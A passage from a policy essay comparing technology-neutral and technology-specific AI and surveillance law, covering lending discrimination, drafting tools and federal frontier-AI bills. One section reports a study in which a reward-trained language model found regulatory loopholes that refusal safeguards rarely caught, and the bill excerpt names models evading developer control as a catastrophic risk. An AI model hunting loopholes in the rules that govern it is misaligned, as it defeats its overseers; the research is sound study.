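The FCC could act quickly on cloned voices because the statute's wording already covered them. An agency with the necessary power may still not use it, as with the European compute threshold, which hasn't changed. American agencies' readings of old statutes have also been less secure since *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges deferred to those readings. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* expects disputes when agencies apply old wording, such as the 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", to technologies that its drafters couldn't have foreseen.

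Courts can extend a rule without waiting for a legislature, as the EU's Court of Justice did for inferred data. They can also widen a gap, as the Supreme Court did for autodialers and the Seventh Circuit did for texts. Courts often disagree with each other. Kerr discusses a case in which an Oklahoma officer looked up a car with California plates and got about 50 records of where it had been. A federal court held that this was a search requiring a warrant, and another court disagreed.

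Legislatures can reach the most people, but their laws don't always last. Fortune reports that Virginia and New Orleans reversed their bans on police face recognition, and a federal court struck down California's broad ban on election deepfakes. New bills can also repeat the old limit of covering only biometrics. *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) describes a bill that would stop two immigration agencies from using face recognition and "other biometric identification systems". *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports a September proposal to require explicit approval from Congress for federal biometric systems. Lawmakers introduced both after the press had reported on Track. Unless the bills define "biometric" unusually broadly, federal agents could still search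 for people by their clothes.

Settlements can be more detailed than most statutes, even specifying the age of the rental data a program may use, but a RealPage rival that hasn't signed one isn't bound by it. Cities have also acted by ending contracts. *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026) reports that more than 130 cities in 20 states have ended their agreements with Flock. Removing a camera may be the most complete repair, because it prevents every kind of search of its future footage, whether by plate, bumper sticker or coat, but the next city council can easily reverse it by signing a new contract. Flock's own safeguards are weaker still, since the company can change them. Route Fifty's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) notes that more than a dozen states have laws on policing technologies,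 but there is no consistent national framework.

### The selection problem

All seven cases are here because a rule failed, so they can't show how often rules fail. Suppose legislators pass 1,000 rules about technology. Seven cases picked from the rules that new techniques defeat will all be failures, whether there are 50 such rules or 900. Bennett Moses, in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, argues that most new technologies don't create a need for the law to catch up. For example, killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device.

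The choice of cases also affects which kinds of problem appear. Nearly all seven involve a rule that covers too little. In Gutierrez's broader collection, only 13 of the 50 gaps involved rules that covered too much or too little, and unclear rules were far more common. Different repairs would probably look good if the sample consisted of unclear or overly broad rules.

The known cases could also understate the true failure rate, because some failures are hard to see. Fortune reports that police sometimes conceal their use of face recognition, and two pricing programs that have separately learned not to undercut each other may leave no evidence except the prices.

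A fairer estimate would start with every technology rule that a legislature passed in a given year and follow each one, including those that nobody writes about. For 1991, that would include the robocall statute. Researchers would still have to decide whether to count a statute as one rule or several, because the robocall statute's dialer rule failed while its voice rule also covered cloned voices.

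## Arguments for and against technology-neutral wording

Thirty-three years after Congress wrote the robocall statute, its voice rule still covered cloned voices, but its dialer rule had become nearly useless. Comparisons like this are an argument for technology-neutral wording in AI laws. However, people who recommend neutrality don't all want the same thing, and neutral laws have faults too.

### What people mean by neutrality

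In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops distinguished several aims behind calls for technology neutrality. One is to treat competing technologies equally, so that a phone company doesn't face heavier duties because its network uses cables instead of radio. Another is to give conduct the same legal effect online as offline. A third is to word statutes so that legislators don't have to rewrite them whenever products change.

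Using the same wording for every technology can conflict with keeping a rule's effect the same. Suppose anyone may read divorce files at the courthouse. If the court puts the files online under the same rule, employers and neighbors who would never have made the trip can search every file in seconds. To keep the original effect, lawmakers would need a special rule for online files.

*Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), by the internet law scholar Chris Reed, sorts laws by how neutral they are. A technology-indifferent law, such as the law against murder, applies whatever technology people use. An implementation-neutral law regulates one technology without favoring any way of building it. A potentially neutral law was clearly written with one design in mind, though others could comply in theory. The EU's 1999 directive on electronic signatures came close to this last type. It described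 an advanced signature by its functions, but public-key cryptography was the main technique that could perform them.

Because neutrality has different meanings, opponents can all claim to support it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the EU AI Act violated neutrality by defining AI too broadly, and wanted lawmakers to focus on machine learning systems that nobody can interpret. A law limited to those systems would be less neutral in one sense, because it would treat two kinds of AI differently. But the group also had a point about equal treatment, since a simple program that counts as AI may face extra duties that don't apply to ordinary software doing the same job.

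### The case for relying on general law

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that courts can handle most new technology with general law, such as the rules on negligence, contracts and fraud. It accepts that the law sometimes has to change, but says that courts usually only need to clarify how an old principle applies.

Defamation by chatbot best illustrates the case for technology-neutral wording. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Existing law could cover a false statement with no human author, because defamation law has never required the defendant to compose the words. In 1983 a Georgia court accepted that a printing error could be libel, after a phone directory printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Courts ask whether the defendant published the statement and was at fault. A developer could therefore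 be liable for a defective design, or for continuing to publish a false claim after learning about it.

Self-driving cars are a harder case. If a crash results from a known design flaw or a careless human driver, the ordinary rules on defective products and negligence are enough. But a car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and investigators may be unable to tell whether the code, the training data or an interaction between subsystems caused the error. *Law Proofing the Future* acknowledges this problem and says one option is to change nothing, because not everyone who has an accident is entitled to compensation. That would be consistent, but it would leave an injured pedestrian to pay for a mistake that a human driver's insurer might have covered. Legislators could instead make manufacturers pay regardless of fault, but they would have to define which cars the rule covered.

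Elevator law shows what can go wrong when legislators write rules for a specific technology. Courts at first required owners to take reasonable care, as with any other dangerous object. Legislatures then added detailed statutes. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that traveled faster than 200 feet a minute, or just over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities with more than 50,000 people. The age limits were over-inclusive because they excluded careful 17-year-olds, and Minnesota's rule was under-inclusive because an incompetent operator in a small town was just as dangerous.

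However, some of these laws may have had little to do with misunderstanding the technology. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and women complained that the real purpose was to save the jobs for men. Other statutes of the period are much easier to defend because they required safety clutches and automatic doors. Under a general standard such as "reasonable care", an owner may not know that a clutch is necessary until after someone has died.

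*Law Proofing the Future* also argues that regulators lack the detailed knowledge needed to predict technology, and that agencies become slow to revise rules as procedures accumulate. The unchanged European compute threshold is consistent with the argument about slowness. The think tank ITIF also prefers applying existing law to most concerns about AI.

General law does badly in two of the seven cases. If police track someone across a city by their coat and backpack, that person usually can't sue, because American tort law gives people little protection from being watched in public. The Sherman Act is about as general as a statute can be, but it requires an agreement, so it still doesn't cover separate pricing programs. A technology-neutral law can therefore still restrict only one way of causing a harm.

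### How protection can shift without a vote

Paul Ohm's *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) challenges the assumption that laws should be worded to last. A neutral law can keep applying even as new technology shifts the balance the law struck between police and citizens. A law that names a technology eventually becomes outdated, which gives legislators a reason to debate that balance again.

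American law on phone records shows a danger of technology-neutral wording. In 1986 Congress let police record the numbers a phone dialed if they certified to a court that the information was relevant to an investigation, a much lower standard than the one for listening to calls. In 2001 Congress extended the law to "dialing, routing, addressing, and signaling information", which includes data about email and other internet traffic. Congress didn't vote again each time people moved more of their lives online, where the same kind of record can reveal far more than a list of phone calls.

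Legal protection can also expand without a vote. For example, as it becomes easier to identify people from data, more data falls under the GDPR. Companies could raise Ohm's complaint here, because they may acquire duties that no legislator considered.

The weak point in Ohm's argument is the expectation that legislators will repair an outdated law. If nobody with enough influence wants to change it, the law can leave people unprotected for decades. A 1986 statute let investigators obtain emails without a warrant once a provider had stored them for more than 180 days. This made some sense when storage was expensive and people rarely left old messages on a server. Congress had not changed the rule by 2010, when a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant.

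### Vague duties

A broad rule can also fail because people can't tell what it forbids. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Prosecutors used it against Lori Drew, who had helped create a fake profile on the social network MySpace to deceive a teenage girl who later killed herself. A jury convicted Drew of violating the act by breaking the site's terms of service. In 2009 a federal judge threw out the conviction because the law, read that way, didn't give people fair notice that breaking a website's terms could be a crime.

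The same uncertainty can discourage lawful behavior. A researcher who wants to test a website for discrimination may need to create fake accounts, and may give up the project if a prosecutor could treat that as a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly, partly because the government's reading would have covered much ordinary computer use.

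*Law Proofing the Future* treats the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a case study in the dangers of technology-specific lawmaking, since the act applies only to computers. But the trouble in *United States v. Drew* came from the act's vague word "authorization". Technology-neutral rules can be precise, such as a noise limit of 60 decibels at a neighbor's window. Vagueness is therefore an argument against neutral wording only where lawmakers can't find a measurable outcome and have to use words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate".

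### The AI Act's departures from neutrality

The European Commission meant its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act to be technology-neutral and to last. Most duties depended on what people used an AI system for, such as screening job applicants, rather than on how engineers had built it. The proposal didn't provide for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while the bill was still under negotiation, legislators added duties for the companies that provide such models, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk. France, Germany and Italy objected to a stricter tier, arguing that the act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such".

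The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models made it less technology-neutral, but they also made it cover more. A model that can write poems or rank job applicants doesn't have one use that regulators can assess in advance. Under the original proposal, its developer might have had few duties until another company built it into a high-risk product. In this case, naming a kind of technology made the law better prepared for later developments. This was partly luck, because if ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the neutral text would probably have become law without these rules.

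Some supporters of specific rules argue that a law has to name a technology to address its risks. Larger models can gain abilities that their developers didn't plan, while the act's requirements for high-risk systems mainly concern risks that are "reasonably foreseeable" from a system's intended use or likely misuse. This is a good argument for rules that apply before release, when there may be no harm yet for a general law to punish. The argument is much weaker for fraud or defamation, where a court can rule after the harm occurs, regardless of the model's size.

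Technology-neutral duties also leave the details to someone else. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but relies on private standards organizations to define what this means in practice. Engineers can update standards faster than legislators can amend a statute. But industry has a lot of influence in these organizations, and some of the decisions left to them are partly political, such as how many mistakes a hiring program may make about disabled applicants.

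Meyers and colleagues worry instead that parts of the act lock in one way of organizing the AI industry. The act assumes that one company provides a model, another builds a system with it, and a third puts the system to use. But real products may combine several models, some trained on the outputs of others. Cloud platforms offer many models and could help detect problems, but the act barely mentions them. AI agents, which work on their own across changing tasks, fit poorly into either the high-risk or the general-purpose category.

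This can leave gaps after an accident. Suppose a small company builds a tutoring program on a general-purpose model that doesn't pose systemic risk, and the program starts giving children dangerous advice. The act doesn't require the two companies to tell each other about serious incidents, even if the same fault affects fifty other products. Meyers and colleagues propose "value-chain neutrality", under which the law wouldn't favor one division of work without a good reason. Lawmakers could still give one company the main responsibility before a product goes on sale. Once it was on sale, every company in the chain would have to share the information others need to fix a problem.

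The two positions are compatible. Legislators extended the act's reach by naming general-purpose models, but may have limited it by assigning fixed roles to the companies that work with them. A general duty to cooperate would adapt better to new arrangements, but would also make it easier for each company to say that another should have spoken up. Meyers and colleagues suggest official guidance, templates and perhaps a way to settle disputes, which would restore some of the detail their principle leaves out.

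### What detail and vagueness cost

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal economist Louis Kaplow compares the costs of writing and applying laws. A rule, in this sense, is a law whose content is set before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, much of the content is set afterwards, when a court decides what was reasonable. Rules usually cost more to write because lawmakers have to investigate the subject first, while standards usually cost more to apply because drivers, lawyers and judges have to work out what they mean in each case.

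Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, while a standard costs S and s. For n applications, the rule is cheaper if

R + nr < S + ns,

which is the same as

n > (R − S) / (s − r).

Suppose the rule costs $2 million to write and $100 per application, while the standard costs $200,000 to write and $10,000 per application. The rule is then cheaper after 182 applications, which include legal advice about what people may do as well as court cases. If the conduct comes in 20 varieties and each needs its own $2 million study, the rule becomes cheaper only after about 4,000 applications. Rules therefore tend to cost less when the conduct is frequent and similar, and standards when it is rare or varied.

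Fast technological change makes rules more expensive. If lawmakers have to repeat their study every three years, each rule must be applied often enough in that time to justify the cost. Kaplow also considers how people behave. If it costs a driver nothing to learn the speed limit but $500 to get advice about what speed is reasonable, many drivers will guess, and some will guess wrong. A rule that is cheap to learn but slightly wrong can prevent more harm than a better standard that nobody understands.

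By this reasoning, a uniform notice of who paid for an ad suits a rule, because campaigns run huge numbers of similar ads. Price-fixing schemes are rarer and more varied, so a standard suits them better. Legislators can also state an outcome and list techniques under it, which spreads the work of specifying details over time.

### Ignoring race or measuring results in lending

Lenders make millions of similar decisions, but they use many different scoring models, so Kaplow's comparison doesn't clearly favor either kind of law. American lending law has tried both a ban on using certain traits and a rule about results. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress broadened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate based on traits such as race, sex, religion and age. To prove disparate treatment, an applicant has to show that a lender intentionally treated people differently because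 of such a trait. Disparate-impact liability covers apparently neutral policies that harm one group more than others, and it doesn't require intent.

A lender can stop using race by deleting it from its data, but this may not change the results much. Suppose that 2,000 past borrowers belong to group A and 8,000 to group B, and that 70% of group A but 10% of group B live in a certain district. Suppose also that group A's default rate was 4 percentage points higher, perhaps because earlier lenders had sold its members worse loans, and that within each group, living in the district made no difference to the default rate.

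The district then has 1,400 residents from group A and 800 from group B, so 63.6% of its residents belong to group A. Outside it, only 7.7% of borrowers do. A model that knows the district but not the group will give the district's residents an extra default risk of

4 × (0.636 − 0.077) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

The model has used the district as a proxy for the group, although nobody programmed it to and its data didn't include anyone's race. The proxy is crude, since it penalizes 800 people from group B and misses 600 from group A. But a lender with hundreds of variables can combine them to predict group membership much more accurately, just as a shop can combine weak signals from purchases.

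Using the district improves the lender's predictions on average, so this problem remains even if, as one industry group told the federal government, lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a statistical remedy in 2011. The lender includes group membership when it trains the model, so that the district doesn't pick up the group's effect, and then assigns every applicant the same group value when it calculates scores. In this example, the district's extra 2.2 points would disappear. But the lender would have to use race to build the model, which a strict ban on using race might forbid.

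### How hard disparate impact is to prove

The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company in that case required diplomas and test scores that had little to do with the jobs. Federal lending rules, called Regulation B, adopted this "effects test" in 1977. Under the old wording, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a lender could break the law if its practice had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, unless the lender showed a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

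The test is technology-neutral, since it applies to both a loan officer's rule of thumb and a neural network. But applying it requires data on applicants' race, which lenders generally may not ask for except when making home loans. Investigators often estimate race from surnames and addresses, and some estimates are wrong.

Comparisons of approval rates also need enough applicants. Suppose a small lender approves 68% of 200 applicants from one group and 60% of 200 from another. Even if both groups had the same chance of approval, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence that their chances differ. With 2,000 applicants in each group, the same gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Even then, differences in income or debt might explain it.

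A gap in approval rates isn't enough to win the case either. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that plaintiffs must identify a policy that caused the disparity. Identifying one is difficult if a model's decision depends on hundreds of variables. Plaintiffs may also have to show that a less harmful model would serve the lender about as well. Software can help find such a model by training and comparing thousands of alternatives, but an outsider needs the lender's data to use it.

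### The repeal of the federal effects test

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the lending rules in 2011, proposed in November 2025 to remove the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026. In the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits but lacks language about effects. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court relied on effects language in the Fair Housing Act when it allowed disparate-impact claims under that act.

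Opponents also have good legal arguments. A Senate report on the 1976 law said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and named *Griggs* as a guide. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, adds that agencies had accepted this reading for decades and that Congress had amended the law many times without rejecting it. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

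The CFPB also gave policy reasons. It worried that lenders would consider race to avoid liability, and that uncertainty about the effects on different groups would discourage new or cheaper ways of lending. The first worry is real, since a lender needs data or estimates about race to check its results by race. But measuring a disparity is different from giving each applicant a racial bonus or penalty, and Pope and Sydnor's method gives no such bonus or penalty. The second worry applies to vague standards in general, and the CFPB could have reduced it by specifying which tests a lender should run.

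The new official commentary still forbids lenders from using neutral-looking criteria as proxies for a protected trait if they designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on that trait. That would cover a lender who chose the district to avoid group A, but not the lender in the example, whose model picked up the connection by itself. As with cartel law's requirement of an agreement, software can produce the harmful result without the human act that the rule requires. Many opponents told the CFPB that AI was making the effects test more important, for much the same reason.

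Technology-neutral wording keeps a rule from becoming outdated as technology changes, but it doesn't prevent a government from repealing the rule. The effects test had lasted 49 years without becoming technically outdated, yet it was vulnerable to repeal because Congress hadn't written it into the statute.

The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and faces two lawsuits. In May, two housing and lending advocacy groups sued in Washington, D.C., together with the consulting firm BLDS and SolasAI, which sells software for detecting discrimination in algorithms (National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026)). The two companies have a business interest in the effects test, which gives lenders a reason to buy their services. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues,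 and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community organizations filed the second suit in that state (Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026)).

Consumer Finance Monitor expects the first case to reach the Supreme Court eventually and thinks the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. Until then, people can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and over other loans under some state laws. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but the Supreme Court's 2015 decision would still apply.

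Some states have moved in the other direction. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association challenged in federal court (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. If that argument succeeds, a lender could be free to use a model that disadvantages one group but not to use race to correct the disadvantage.

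## Combining a stated outcome with named techniques

Lawmakers can state the outcome they want to prevent, list the techniques that cause it now, and give someone the job of revising the list. Drafters have several tools for this, all already used in enacted laws or treaties.

### The drafting tools

The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices combines a general ban with a list of practices, originally 31, that always count as unfair, such as falsely claiming that a product cures an illness. Companies know that the listed practices are illegal, and officials can use the general ban against new ones. But the list can change only through new legislation. Legislators first added to it in 2019, banning, among other things, the resale of event tickets bought with software that gets around purchase limits. Until then, anyone who objected to that practice had to show that it was unfair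 under the general ban.

A law can define something by its effect and also list examples. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 defines a disability as an impairment that substantially limits a "major life activity". The Supreme Court read that phrase strictly in 2002, so in 2008 Congress added an open-ended list of activities, including lifting, reading and concentrating. Examples can also make a law narrower. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), prosecutors had used a law against destroying any "record, document, or tangible object" to charge a fisherman who threw undersized fish overboard. The Court held that the law didn't cover fish, even though they are tangible objects, partly because the words beside "tangible object" were about records.

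The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to organisms made with gene-editing tools invented after it was written. This broad wording prevents countries from avoiding the ban by using a new technique, but it doesn't help detect secret violations. The treaty allows agents for peaceful purposes and has no inspection system to check what they are for. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge weapons program anyway.

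A **safe harbor** protects people who follow specified steps. Company executives often know things that would make it illegal for them to trade their firm's shares. Under Rule 10b5-1, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000, they have a defense if they committed to the trades in a written plan before they learned the information. The rule made it clearer how executives could sell shares lawfully, but it let them start trading soon after adopting a plan. In December 2022, the commission added a waiting period of about three months for directors and officers.

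**Delegated updating.** In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, with limits on computing performance and on the speed at which chips exchange data. The following month Nvidia announced the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data slowly enough to fall outside the limits. The department could remove the data-exchange test without a new statute, but it did not do so until October 2023, 11 months after Nvidia's announcement.

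An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, which is one answer to Paul Ohm's worry that a neutral law can quietly expand. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records, was due to expire at the end of 2005. But Congress extended it several times before the public learned in 2013 that the government was using it to collect most Americans' phone records. The deadlines made Congress vote but did not ensure an informed debate. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the section lapsed in 2020.

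Since 1962, American law has put the burden of proof on drug companies, which must show that a new drug works before they can sell it. This makes sense because the company has the drug and can pay for trials, but it delays useful drugs and favors companies that can afford the trials. It also depends on having an agreed test, and a developer told to prove that its AI model is safe would have no equivalent of a clinical trial.

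### One police rule written three ways

The tools are easier to judge in a complete example. Consider a state that wants to limit how police track people, and four things its police might do:

1. An officer uses software to compare a picture of a robber with driver's license photos.
2. Software follows an unnamed man in a green coat through 40 cameras over two days.
3. An officer watches an hour of video from one shop, in which a known suspect leaves and comes back.
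4. A camera at a city market counts shoppers and keeps no images.

This example assumes that legislators want police to get a warrant for the first two and to be free to do the others. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that AI policy works better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm. The harms here are being wrongly identified and being followed, so a rule about only one will miss the other.

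The first version names the technique: "Police may not use software to identify a person by their face without a warrant." It covers the face match but not the clothing search, so it does not cover Veritone's Track. A rule on a technique can also cover harmless uses. San Francisco amended its face-recognition ban in 2019 partly because the ban had made it unlawful for the city to issue iPhones that unlock by scanning the owner's face.

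The second version states the outcome: "Police may not follow an identifiable person across places or times without a warrant." It probably covers the clothing search, although police could argue that the man isn't identifiable until someone finds his name. It doesn't cover the face match, because putting a name to one picture isn't following anyone. Read literally, it also covers the officer watching the shop video, because the suspect appears at two different times. It even covers an officer who tails a suspect on foot.

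The third version combines the two:

1. Police may not follow a person without a warrant, or have anyone else do so. Following means using recordings to establish a person's movements, by any means, between different places or over more than 24 hours. It makes no difference whether the police know the person's name.
2. A court must presume that police are following a person if they use software to match a face, body, gait, clothing, belongings or vehicle across recordings. Police can rebut this by proving that the matches didn't reveal any one person's movements. The presumption doesn't apply in criminal trials.
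3. Police may not use software to identify a person by their face without a warrant, even from a single image.
4. An officer may watch up to 24 hours of recordings from one place without matching software. Police may count people if they keep no images or data about individuals.
5. If someone's life is in immediate danger, police may act first and apply for a warrant within 48 hours.
6. The state privacy agency must review the list in clause 2 every year and may add techniques after 30 days' public notice. An addition expires after two years unless the legislature adopts it.
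7. Courts must exclude evidence that police obtained by breaking this law, and the person affected may sue. An officer commits a crime only by knowingly breaking clause 3, or by knowingly using a technique listed in clause 2 to follow someone without a warrant.

The table shows which uses would require a warrant.

| Use | Legislators' aim | Technique only | Outcome only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
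| Face match | Yes | Yes | No (error) | Yes |
| Search by clothing | Yes | No (error) | Probably | Yes |
| Watching one recording | No | No | Probably (error) | No |
| Counting shoppers | No | No | No | No |

How much each error matters depends on how common the activity is. Suppose a police department makes 200 face matches and 300 clothing searches in a year, and its officers watch 5,000 recordings like the one from the shop. The technique version doesn't cover the 300 clothing searches. The outcome version doesn't cover the 200 face matches, and it also requires 5,000 unnecessary warrants. At two hours of paperwork each, those warrants would take 10,000 hours, so the department would probably ignore the rule or stop watching videos.

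The combined version gets all four uses right, but it was written with them in mind, and it gets other cases wrong. For example, a detective who pieces together a robber's route from six shops' cameras an hour after the crime would need a warrant, even if she did all the work by eye. Legislators could exempt work done without software, since the labor involved limits how many people police can follow. But then a department could have software find every green coat in each recording separately and have an officer link the sightings. Under the current draft, that department might rebut the presumption in clause 2 but would still break clause 1. This is the main reason to keep a general duty as a backup to the list.

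The 24-hour limit is also a proxy, so police could avoid it by stopping at 23 hours. The combined version is more than 15 times as long as either of the others, so officers would need training to follow it.

### Fair notice in criminal law

Clause 7 applies criminal penalties only to listed techniques because the US Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid. A duty may be too vague to enforce with criminal penalties even if it is clear enough to enforce through a civil lawsuit.

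American drug law combines a list of banned drugs with a broader definition. Chemists can escape the list by slightly changing a molecule, so in 1986 Congress extended the law to "analogues", which have a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a listed drug and have, or are represented as having, a similar effect. Chemists can disagree about what is substantially similar. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or what features made it an analogue. The Court said this requirement reduces any vagueness problem.

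Requiring knowledge helps with fair notice, but it makes cases harder to win. It also works poorly when software causes harm that nobody intended, as when pricing programs learn not to undercut each other. A civil rule or a regulator's order suits these cases better. A regulator can specify in the order exactly what a company must stop doing, and legislators can set penalties for anyone who knowingly disobeys it.

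Fair notice also limits how an agency can update a list. A new entry can make conduct criminal only from the date it takes effect, so conduct before then goes unpunished unless another law covers it.

### Who should update a list, and how fast

Agencies can be much faster than legislatures when they have a narrow job and a procedure designed for speed. Under the drug laws, the attorney general can temporarily ban a substance that poses an imminent hazard, starting 30 days after giving notice. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991. The ban lasts two years and can be extended for a third while officials study the substance. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress extended that temporary ban repeatedly and did not make it permanent until July 2025.

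Other agencies have been slow to write even a first definition. In March 2022 Congress told the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, to decide which cyber incidents companies running critical infrastructure must report. CISA proposed a definition in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule. Banning one more chemical is faster partly because it affects few lawful businesses, while a reporting rule affects thousands of companies that want to comment on it.

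These examples weren't chosen at random, so they don't show how long an average update takes. But they suggest a reasonable division of work, in which an agency could add techniques quickly and temporarily, and the legislature could decide whether to keep them. The agency shouldn't be able to change the stated outcome, because the outcome determines what people are free to do. An agency that reports to the officials it regulates may never add any techniques, so the draft gives the job to a privacy agency instead of the police.

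Fast updating also takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal to require assessments of new models before release. The requirement would be effective only if the responsible agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could keep up with every frontier release.

### Will AI speed up the search for loopholes?

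AI could also help people find gaps in a rule, even when the technique they then use has nothing to do with AI. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this in 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed fixes that lawmakers or regulators had later made. A language model read the rules and a description of what counted as success, then proposed strategies. A simulator scored the strategies, and training rewarded the model for better scores. The researchers didn't ask it to look for loopholes, but whenever it found one, they patched the rules and continued.

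The trained model rediscovered about 61% of the historical loopholes. When loopholes were patched, the model moved on to subtler strategies. Safeguards that make models refuse harmful requests rarely helped, since the task looked like ordinary problem-solving.

The model had most of this ability before the extra training, since it found about 54% of the loopholes without it when given the same number of attempts. It may also have read about some of them, because the real loopholes had been discussed publicly. The other 40 systems were invented to address this problem, but the researchers had planted loopholes in them. No court or regulator examined the strategies, so some might fail in practice. On the other hand, the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is small and far behind the best models of late 2026. The study is good evidence that AI makes the search easier, but weaker evidence about how many of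 the loopholes would work.

Cheaper searching matters most in fields such as tax and finance, where finding a gap used to take expensive lawyers. It would have made less difference in the seven cases, where the obstacle was the cost of using the gap. People could see without a language model that a rule about faces doesn't cover coats, or that a rule about paid ads doesn't cover unpaid posts.

Lawmakers can use the same tools to test a bill before they pass it, and Liu and colleagues suggest that loophole searches could be used to audit rules. How much this would help depends on whether companies later find the same loopholes as the test. Suppose a bill has 20 loopholes, and a test finds 60% of them. Drafters fix those 12, leaving eight. If companies use a similar model that misses the same eight, fixing the 12 has solved most of the problem. If their searches also find 60% of loopholes but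 are independent of the drafters' search, they will find about five of the eight.

Companies also have the advantage of acting after a law is written. Its text stays the same while models improve, and a company can search it for gaps for years without telling anyone. Legislators often agree on amendments in the last hours of a negotiation, when there may be no time for another test. They therefore need to repeat the test after enactment, and a scheduled review is a good time for that. Someone also has to decide which gaps are mistakes, because a model can't tell from the text alone whether legislators left a gap on purpose.

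### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
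| Status | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | Verification, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards before internal use or release |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version introduced in July, combines several of the drafting tools. It starts with a functional definition of a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, uses nearly the same words. Both then add the same compute threshold of more than 10^26 operations in training.

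The July text also sorts developers by size. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. These tiers draw on the idea of regulating the company instead of the model, but a developer's safety plan needs to cover only its frontier models. If a very large developer distills a frontier model into a smaller one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the plan doesn't have to cover the smaller model.

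The bill defines the harm as an outcome. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that isn't publicly available.
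- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This list is closed, so it limits the outcome rather than giving examples of it. If a model gave hospitals bad dosing advice that killed 60 patients, the deaths might fall outside the definition. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up across many small events. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier draft of the bill didn't have that limit.

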